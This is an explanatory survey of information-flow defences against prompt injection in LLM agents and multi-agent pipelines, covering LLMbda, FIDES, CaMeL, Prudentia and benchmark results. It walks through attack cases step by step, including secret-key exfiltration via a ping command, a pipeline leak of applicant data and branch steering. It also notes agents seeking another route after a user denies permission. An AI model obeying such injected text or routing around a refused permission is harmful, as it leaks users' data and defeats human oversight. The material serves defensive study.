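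Garby and colleagues wanted noninterference even for agents that write and run their own code. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for describing functions. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The language has commands to prompt the model, copy a conversation and clear it. A programmer can therefore create a quarantined model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, using it to ask a question about untrusted data and then discarding it.

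Part of their motivation was that information-flow control is easy to get wrong. They found a leak in CaMeL that occurs when a program skips a step. In a simplified version, a program sets a public variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low, and emails the attacker if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable never gets a secret label, the email goes out, and the attacker learns that the balance is high.

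LLMbda prevents this kind of leak by also labelling the current branch of the program. The interpreter stops the run if a secret determined which branch is running and that branch would add to a public conversation.

Stopping a run can itself reveal information, and this caused the second leak in CaMeL. The policy may block a run depending on a secret, and CaMeL retries failed runs in a loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels. An attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time through repeated runs. Garby and colleagues' own agent keeps its retries inside the tracked system. It first tests its plan on an artificial bank account, where all responses can be trusted, and then runs the finished plan on the real one.

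A language model's replies are partly random, so their theorem compares probabilities. Take an observer and two inputs that differ only in what the observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that a run on each input finishes with the visible result q. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(q), adding up to at most 1, such that for every result q

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

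If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1 and must be identical, so the observer learns nothing. If some runs don't finish, for example because the interpreter stopped them, μ and ν can differ slightly. Their statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all visible results, is at most the average of the two failure rates. If those rates are 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 3%.

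This guarantee applies to integrity as well as confidentiality. For integrity, it means that untrusted input can't affect any result labelled as trusted, apart from whether the run finishes. Practical agents need exceptions, so LLMbda has an endorsement command. It replaces the integrity half of a label and leaves the confidentiality half unchanged:

(untrusted, secret) → (trusted, secret)

If an agent endorses the category of a private email, such as "complaint", the category becomes trusted but remains secret. A second theorem shows that the guarantee for secrets holds whatever untrusted input an attacker supplies and however the program uses endorsement. The same construction works for declassification with the roles of confidentiality and integrity swapped, so a program can relax one property without weakening the guarantee for the other.

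FIDES can also accept a short untrusted answer, but Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a run whether this was an intended exception or a real leak. In LLMbda, each endorsement is a command in the program that a reviewer can find. Garby and colleagues also checked their proofs by computer, using the same interpreter that calls the model. The theorems assume correct labels, and the calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, which simplifies the case of an agent that uses outside services.

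They tested their agent on simulated banking tasks, using three models and 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task where the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan had endorsed the file, so the false payment details counted as trusted. About two-thirds of the task-attack combinations were easy to resist, because the agent's plan would never contain the calls the attacker needed.

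Without attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 with its policies off and 18 with them on. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the difference between 36 and 32 could easily be due to chance. Endorsement accounted for some of the agent's successes. When Garby and colleagues removed it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

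### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. This version uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of lists of readers.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, much like the one at Cline. An attacker submits a report that instructs the agent to read a file of secrets and publish the contents as a comment. The agent reads the report directly, so the context becomes untrusted. The model may follow the instruction and open the file, which also makes the context private. But the comment tool accepts only public data, so the program blocks the comment or asks the user to approve it. If the attacker had instead instructed the agent to overwrite a file,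 the program would have stopped the write because the file-writing tool doesn't accept an untrusted context.

It is less clear what would happen if the attacker asked for a false comment with no secret in it. The post's introduction describes the comment tool as unavailable while any untrusted content is in the context, but the example code limits that tool only to protect confidentiality. That limit alone wouldn't stop the false comment, so a developer who copies the example should test this case.

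If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the program treats it as trusted and public, according to the release post. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed, which is true only for integrity. If the forgotten tool returns salary records, the program will treat them as public and let the agent send them anywhere. A developer can change the default to private, but then harmless unlabelled data will also block public messages.

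According to the documentation, FIDES is available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, but Microsoft notes that this support covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server.

FIDES still appears to be experimental. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's release notes, lists a Python version from 13 November with a new experimental option for labelling messages that an application adds to the prompt. The same version fixes several problems with resuming saved conversations, so the program now treats messages without a verified label cautiously and rejects an altered or incomplete history.

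## What does enforcement cost, and what still gets through?

In tests of FIDES, label checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, but they also kept the agent from finishing many of its user's tasks. Newer models and better planning have since recovered much of this loss. Some attacks still get through because they break no rule. For example, an attack can put a false statement in a summary that the agent has permission to send. Others get through because someone chose the wrong label, left a gap in the policy or approved a request without reading it.

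### The FIDES tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want the agent to do. The tasks cover four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The researchers paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and wrote instructions for using them. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the figures are averages over five runs.

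They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which puts everything it reads straight into the prompt:

| | Successful injections, AgentDojo's count | After manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 160 | 152 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Basic planner, policy checks on | 20 | 0 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 3 | 0 |

Without checks, FIDES still hides untrusted data in variables, but its planner can open a variable and follow an instruction inside it. Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic planner, which seems too strong. Each of the 36 injection tasks was paired with at least 16 user tasks, making at least 576 attacks, and the 152 that succeeded are at most about a quarter of those.

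The zeros depend on what the researchers excluded. They read through the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful and removed three kinds:

- Attacks that the program had blocked. AgentDojo counts one Slack attack as soon as the model requests a tool, even if the program refuses to run it.
- Actions that the policy allowed, such as adding an event with no other participants to the user's calendar.
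- Attacks that changed only the agent's text. One travel injection makes the agent say that the user should visit a particular place.

Leaving out blocked actions is clearly right. An unwanted calendar event is still something the attacker chose, though Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy could block it. A planted recommendation is a failure of judgment integrity, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still affect the agent in ways the policy allowed.

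The researchers also knew where the attacks would be when they labeled the data. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks appeared in it. If one attack used the body of an email, they treated every email body as untrusted. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company would have to predict where attacks will appear, and the test doesn't measure how well it would do that.

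The policy for most of the consequential tools, including payments, checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but did not check the labels on the arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill that had arrived by email, the planner could pass the account number from the email to the payment tool without reading it, and the program would allow the payment. AgentDojo's attacks are written as instructions, so the zeros are little evidence of protection against an attacker who only puts a false account number on the bill.

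No one designed the attacks to get around FIDES, either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers have tested defences of this type mostly on fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences, which relied on the model or on detectors, had looked strong on such sets. Other researchers then wrote attacks against each one, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

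A label check should be harder to attack, because the label depends on where the text came from and rewording the text can't change it. Narisetty and colleagues found some support for this with Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to get past it did no better, at 2.6%. But that test used a single handwritten attack on a small, weak model. *A2M* (2026) reports higher attack success rates, about 11% to 23%, for checks inspired by FIDES on the model GLM-4.6. Those checks were not FIDES itself, and the difference may lie in the policy.

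### How many tasks the agent could still finish

Costa and colleagues also measured how many tasks each planner completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

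With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic planner. Without checks, FIDES completed 61% and the basic planner 84%, so most of the gap between FIDES with checks and the unprotected planner existed before the checks were turned on. GPT-4o often confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it needed to.

Travel is the exception, where the basic planner with checks did much better than FIDES. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as no secret reaches the wrong person, and none does in this setting. The basic planner can therefore read hotel reviews and still use those tools. FIDES gains little by hiding the reviews in variables, which it then has to handle correctly.

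Enforcement also interferes more with tasks that are not data independent, meaning that the agent can't decide their steps in advance. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner has read the file, its context is untrusted and the program blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended behavior, though the user would still have to make the payment herself.

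They classified 20 of the 97 tasks as depending on the data in this way. Most were in banking and Slack, so if FIDES completed every other task, it would reach 95% in workspace and 90% in travel, but only about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. With OpenAI's o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 64.5% in workspace, 68% in travel, 56.2% in banking and 54.3% in Slack. A better model could therefore still help a lot in workspace and travel, but not much in banking and Slack unless the policy changes.

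These ceilings are approximate because AgentDojo can count a task as a success when the agent guessed without the information it should have used. For example, in one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change her password if she had any suspicious transactions. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the planner used only dates and amounts, flagged a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password. In the travel tasks, a planner that could never open a variable also recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

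*Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026), which compares its own defence with a modified FIDES, warns that an overly restrictive defence replaces unsafe tool use with unfinished tasks and invented answers. If an invented answer is wrong, it could mislead the user as badly as a malicious email.

It isn't clear how often real tasks depend on the data. Every task in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, requires the agent to change its plan as it works and to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness on this benchmark. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that an agent operating a graphical interface could often write a single plan in advance, with checks for what it might find on the screen. Many tasks that seem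 to depend on the data may only need a plan with more branches.

A strict policy can reduce task completion even for a newer model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. The rule blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the completion rate without attacks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. One of the models had resisted every attack without the rule, so the test showed no security benefit for that model. But each condition had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, far too few to conclude that the model never needs the rule.

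### Counting interruptions

Few companies would let an unprotected agent make payments without asking anyone. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026) that the earlier comparisons were unfair for this reason. Those comparisons required the protected agent to finish without any help, while the unprotected one acted as if a person had approved everything. The 2026 paper, which shares several authors with the FIDES paper, instead counts how often each agent has to interrupt someone.

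Let vᵢ be the number of tool calls in task i that need a person's approval because the program can't determine that they comply with the policy. The paper defines two measures:

- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of vᵢ over the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ ≤ k.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the last. Its load is 5. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its completion rate with unlimited approvals is 75%.

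Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a planner that uses FIDES's labels and checks but is designed to avoid triggering the checks. It is given the label of its own context and the policy for each tool. Before it opens an untrusted variable, it must state its reason and list the tools it will call afterwards.

The planner can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. For example, an email from an outsider might list ten tasks the user wants done. If the planner reads the email without her endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and she has to approve each of the ten actions. If she endorses the email first, she only has to be interrupted once.

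These are the results on AgentDojo for GPT-5, the newest model in the paper:

| Planner | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Interruptions across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

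With no approvals, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the basic planner did with unlimited approvals. It interrupted the user about once for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic planner did so about three times for every four tasks. This is much better than the 2025 figures suggested was possible, though GPT-5 has since been overtaken as well.

Prudentia's improvement over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks with no approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%, and Prudentia interrupted the user three times as often. The measure of user load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can appear to need little help because it fails the tasks that need the most.

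Extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic planner with label checks, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the setting. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce these costs, and for most office work a few cents matter less than an interruption.

The tests involved no real users. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and reject every malicious one. This assumption matters particularly for endorsement, because if the email with the ten jobs also contains a hidden instruction, the user's single approval makes that instruction trusted too. Ten separate requests would be tedious, but each would give her a chance to notice that something was wrong.

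Prudentia has no equivalent option for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether someone should release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user has to approve each message.

### False text in a permitted message

None of these planners checks whether a summary is true, so the manager in the running example may still receive the attacker's false delivery date. If he moves a product launch because of it, the attacker has caused a consequential action without the agent calling a tool it shouldn't.

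*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a borderline case in which a user asked an agent to book one hotel and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's crude test, since the policy allows an agent to show public reviews to the user. That is fair when the agent is clearly quoting, but less fair if it repeats the recommendation as its own advice, which the policy would also have allowed.

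Costa and colleagues note that the planted text keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could mark it for readers. The manager would then see that the delivery date came from outside the company and could check it before moving the launch. But nearly every summary of outside email would carry the same mark, including the accurate ones, so readers might soon ignore it.

### Wrong choices within an approved plan

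An attacker can also affect which part of an approved plan the agent carries out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this branch steering and distinguishes it from ordinary injection, which makes the agent do something that isn't in the plan. In branch steering, the attacker adds no instruction but supplies data that makes the agent take a branch that suits the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this limit in their extension of CaMeL, where untrusted data can select an existing branch but can't add one.

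Costa and colleagues give an example that could go wrong in this way. A user asks an agent to look up a hotel in Paris and book it if its rating is above 4. The planner uses the quarantined model to determine from the reviews whether the rating is high enough, and books the room when the output is "true". Anyone who can write a review could try to make the quarantined model output "true" for a bad hotel. The booking would still be in the plan, and the user asked for it under that condition.

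FIDES can restrict an answer to yes or no, but this doesn't prevent a false answer, and the FIDES tests didn't include yes-or-no answers. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) use a similar restriction and acknowledge that a compromised model can still choose a false value from the allowed list. The system's designers have to decide separately whether to trust that value.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by taking the answer from a better source. If the booking site calculates the rating itself, ordinary code can compare that number with 4, and the text of the reviews no longer matters. An attacker could still raise the rating with fake reviews, but not with a single persuasive one. If there is no better source, the program can ask the user before taking an expensive branch.

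Another approach is to detect when a suspicious source has influenced a tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. If the answer is no, the source influenced the call. This takes an extra model call for each source and action, and the confidence score is only the model's own estimate. The method replaces one source at a time, so it could miss an attacker who sends the same instruction in two emails, since either email alone would produce the tool call.

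Detecting attacks by testing whether a source influenced a tool call works best when the source shouldn't have affected the call at all. An email that the user wants summarised shouldn't cause the agent to forward her mail, so any influence is suspicious. But hotel reviews are supposed to affect a booking, so the test would find their influence whether they were honest or not.

### Secrets revealed by the choice of action

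The corresponding problem for confidentiality is that people can learn a secret from which tools the agent calls. Suppose a user who is waiting for medical results asks her assistant to read her doctor's email and cancel Friday's team meeting if the news is bad. The cancellation doesn't mention the results, but colleagues who know she was waiting for them can guess what they are.

Explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces, doesn't cover this kind of leak. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, the rule for cancelling a calendar event checked only whether the decision was trusted. If the doctor's email were both trusted and secret, the program would let the cancellation through.

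In this example, the user would probably accept the risk, because she asked to cancel the meeting. The risk is greater when she can't foresee what an action will reveal.

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. They found that most of the defences control actions well but handle data theft and indirect leaks poorly. AgentDojo wouldn't show this difference, because it tests whether the attacker's task succeeded. Its results would not include, for example, an indirect leak that let one of the user's colleagues guess correctly about the user's health.

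### Wrong labels and incomplete policies

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the labels are correct. Marking an attacker's text as trusted, or a private record as public, removes the protection. The opposite mistakes are safer but block legitimate work or produce more requests for approval.

Some mistakes happen before the program sees the data. Systems of this type normally treat whatever the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that someone could trick the user into pasting untrusted text into a request, where it would get a trusted label. Checking the sender's address helps with email, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication establishes where something came from "rather than safety or correctness".

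Labels can also be too coarse. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a link to reset her password. Her mailbox contains a message from the real service and another from a similar-looking address at a different provider. In the 2025 tests, FIDES failed to return the right link because it treated the two messages as equally untrusted. In a later run that Kolluri and colleagues published, Prudentia could read the senders' addresses but not the message bodies, and it opened the right message. This required separate labels for the address and the body, and a mail server that had checked the address.

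A policy can be wrong even when the data is labeled correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but its designers had exempted `ping`, a command that checks whether another machine is reachable. The attacker hid an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. To do this, the computer had to look up the address on the attacker's server, which sent the keys to the attacker.

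It is also easy to overlook tools that combine actions. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A program that checks only the context label before the call will find nothing secret, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. By the time the tool returns a secret result, it has already sent the email. Before the check, their system therefore adds the label it expects the tool's result to have. This works only if someone has described the tool correctly.

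*Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed the model was already compromised and inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, to see what the rules would stop. Across four settings, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy had no rule for a particular pair of actions.

Writing a complete policy is difficult because people state their wishes in ordinary language. "Do not share sensitive data" is a clear instruction to a colleague, but a program needs rules that specify which data is sensitive and who counts as an outsider. A language model can translate the sentence into formal rules, but the program will also enforce any mistakes in them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliable translation as an open research problem.

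### Approval fatigue

When a policy can't settle a case, the usual solution is to ask the user. This works only if she reads and understands the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or tiredness more than trust in the agent.

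*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything without asking. Some users did this to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, some of which are also among the 80, the request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

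An option to "always allow" an action reduces the number of approval requests, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that it quietly extends what the agent can do without supervision. It also notes that most approval requests in real products show only the raw command on one line. Some products can use a language model to review actions instead, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have little or no control over how it decides. Using a model as the reviewer also brings back the risk that an attacker's text will manipulate a model's decision.

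Approval fatigue affects both integrity and confidentiality. A user tired of approval prompts may approve a payment to an attacker or a message that discloses a colleague's medical treatment. The second mistake may be easier to make, because she knows the recipient and the problem is in the message text.

Label checks can reduce the number of requests, as Prudentia did with GPT-5, and make each request more informative. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the program show where the data came from and how it is labelled. In the running example, the program could show that the summary draws on an email from an unknown sender, and that the manager wasn't a recipient of two of the messages. Nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with this information, or whether they consider each request more carefully when there are seven instead of fifty.

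*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. If the policy covers only the route the user refused, the agent may reach the same result by a different one without asking again.

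## Why does securing each agent not secure the pipeline?

A defence such as CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, so something must count as trusted from the start. For a single agent, this is the user's request. In a pipeline, most agents get their requests from another agent, which may have built them from emails, web pages or database records. An attacker's text can therefore reach an agent as an instruction even if every agent follows its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for data losing its untrusted label when one agent's output becomes another agent's trusted instruction. Secrets can leak in a similar way, because an agent can pass on a fact without passing on who may read it.

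### Three protected agents and one leak

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a pipeline of three agents. A database agent could query a table of job applicants, a notification agent could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator took the user's request and delegated parts of it to the other two. Each agent ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both its planning model and its quarantined model. The user asked the pipeline to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the applicants. The database contained an attacker's instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

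The attack worked as follows:

1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program to get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent ran a simple query and returned the records, including the attacker's instruction. No planning model read them.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the records, and the attacker's instruction survived in the summary.
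4. The orchestrator's program added the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the whole text to the notification agent as its request.
5. The notification agent's planning model read this request and wrote a program with two calls, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The label disappears at the fourth step. Until then, the orchestrator's program could trace the summary back to the database. The notification agent receives a single piece of text and trusts all of it as its user's request. It then makes its plan from that request, and nothing changes the plan afterwards, as CaMeL requires. The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs with and without the attack, so testing either alone would not have revealed a problem.

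### Would a reader check have stopped the email?

Peters-Gill and colleagues configured none of CaMeL's policies, because any choice would have been arbitrary and they only needed to show that control flow could fail. That is reasonable for a claim about integrity, but it means the leak had two causes. An attacker could change the plan, and nothing checked where private data went.

A rule that only permitted readers may receive the applicants' details should have blocked the email. However, the notification agent would have had to apply the rule, and it no longer had the labels. Its planning model had copied the applicants' names and jobs from the request into its program as ordinary text. If the agent had treated its user's text as trusted and public, as FIDES normally does, the email would have passed the check because nothing in it would have been labelled private.

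The handover therefore removed both the secrecy label and the untrusted label. A reader check would have stopped the leak only if the notification agent had received the list of permitted readers with the summary. A cruder rule that needs no labels, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company, would also have stopped it.

Reader checks don't help when the attacker isn't trying to steal a secret. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a pipeline to look at the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. The sites contained an instruction to send a link to a third person, Alice. The orchestrator copied the text of Dora's page into its request to the Slack agent, which messaged Dora and also sent Alice the link. The link came from a public page, so a reader check would have allowed the message.

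### When does control-flow integrity compose?

An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Branch steering doesn't count as a violation. The property composes if a pipeline is guaranteed to have it whenever each of its agents does.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it usually doesn't compose. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where every agent except the top one has a single parent, which calls it like a tool and acts as its user. They make two assumptions about what the agents can do:

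- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call one and then use its result in the arguments to the other. Child agents count as tools, and both calls may go to the same tool.

Under these assumptions, a tree with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data does not have control-flow integrity, even if each agent does.

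To prove this, take an agent A with a tool T that returns untrusted data. Since A isn't alone in the tree, it has a child or a parent:

- If A has a child, some request makes A call T and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result.
- If A has a parent, some request makes the parent ask A for T's result and then send A another instruction that depends on it.

In both cases, an agent plans from an instruction that untrusted data has influenced, so the pipeline's plan depends on untrusted data. This assumes that the agent makes different plans for different instructions, as any useful agent does.

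The theorem shows only that some request exposes the pipeline. Many requests may be safe, and an attacker may gain little from the ones that aren't. A designer can also remove the second assumption. If the program keeps tool results out of other agents' instructions, the proof no longer applies. The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, works this way.

Boundary laundering was rare in their larger test. They adapted AgentDojo by dividing the tools in each setting among two to four agents under an orchestrator, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL on each agent separately, these rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%, and no attacks succeeded against the other three models. In total, about nine attacks succeeded despite CaMeL, all through boundary laundering.

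Protecting each agent is therefore well worth doing. But AgentDojo is a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages to each other could probably succeed more often than its attacks do.

### When protecting each agent is enough

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) describes an attack on a similar pipeline. CaMeL should stop this attack even if it protects each agent separately. The pipeline's database has a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when it is working for a user with the right permissions. The attacker lacks those permissions but can get text into the public table.

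The attacker waits for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the attacker's text along with the answer, fetches the social security numbers, and tells the orchestrator that the list must go to a particular address. The orchestrator then has the notification agent email the list there. The access control never fails, because the user who asked was allowed to see the private table.

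Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025 with 3,000 runs each. GPT-4.1-mini was the most vulnerable and leaked the numbers about once every four to nine queries, depending on the database and the version of the attack. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them in one of its 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

With CaMeL, the database agent decides on its queries before it reads the public table, so the attacker's text can't add a query to the private table. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, the attack failed in all five trials, and the pipeline still answered the ordinary questions correctly.

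Five trials are very weak evidence. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded only about once in every 17 to 56 queries, so all five attempts would probably have failed anyway. A better reason to believe the result is that the attack needs the database agent to make a query outside its plan. The attack in the job applicant case needed no such query, because the user had asked for the same records that the attacker wanted.

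Even here, the protection depends on the orchestrator's plan. If the orchestrator uses the database agent's first answer to write a follow-up question, the attacker's text could reach the database agent's planning model in that question, and the agent could then query the private table.

### A robust model can fail behind a weaker one

Pipelines also weaken defences that rely on the model to detect an attack. Naik and colleagues ran the orchestrator on Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted every attack, and the other agents on GPT-4.1-mini. The attacker then succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the malicious instruction, and Claude didn't detect the paraphrase.

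They also compared a database agent working alone with one behind an orchestrator. Neither arrangement could send email, so the attacker tried to get private data copied into the public table. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, Claude resisted every attempt when working alone, but failed about once in every 78 to 500 queries with an orchestrator. GPT-4.1 failed roughly three to five times as often with an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with one. A model's resistance when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in a pipeline, which may be lower or higher.

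### Fourteen attack routes on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a wider range of attacks on a pipeline that analyses company filings. It had an orchestrator and five specialist agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The 14 routes fall into four groups:

- **User input (3 routes):** for example, text that imitates a system instruction.
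- **Tool outputs (4 routes):** for example, an instruction in a document that the retrieval agent reads.
- **Messages between agents (4 routes):** for example, an instruction that a compromised agent includes in its answer.
- **Orchestration (3 routes):** attempts to make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, combine results wrongly or keep a compromised task running.

They compared four defences with a baseline that had only instructions in the agents' prompts:

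| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence helped much against every route of attack. The filters check the format and length of each message and use a classifier to look for instructions. They greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs but made no difference to attacks in messages between agents. The filters also checked those messages, so this result is odd, and Paul and Nandy don't explain it.

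Limiting tools by role doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the tools it does have, or from asking another agent to act for it. In the job applicant example, the notification agent was supposed to have its email tool, so this defence would not have prevented the leak.

The large effect of signed messages is hard to explain. A cryptographic signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. But an agent that copies an instruction from a web page into its answer will sign that answer as usual. The orchestrator's message about the job applicants would also have had a valid signature.

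One system attaches a record of which agents contributed to each message. This could help if the receiving agent used the record to decide what to trust, but the record lists only agents, so it doesn't show when part of the text originally came from an outsider.

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 31.2% for the baseline and 4.2% with all four defences. Each route had the same number of attacks, so the overall rate should be the average of the groups, weighted by their number of routes. For the baseline, this gives

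(3 × 19 + 4 × 43 + 4 × 31 + 3 × 28) / 14 = 31.2%,

which matches. For the combined defences, it gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%,

not 4.2%. Either figure is a large improvement, but the mismatch suggests an error somewhere. Some of the group rates are also puzzling. With 50 attacks on each of four routes, 2.8% would be 5.6 successful attacks.

For each route, the researchers published the highest rate among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, so the rates across all the routes may be higher than any single model's. But they used a fixed set of 50 attack texts for each route, which they had refined to get past the prompts but had not adapted to the four defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

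### Trusting the sender instead of the content

An orchestrator can also put too much trust in an agent's name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four helper agents, one of which had a harmful goal. They varied what the orchestrator was told about each helper, such as whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Swapping these family labels, without changing the models behind them, nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful helper's answer.

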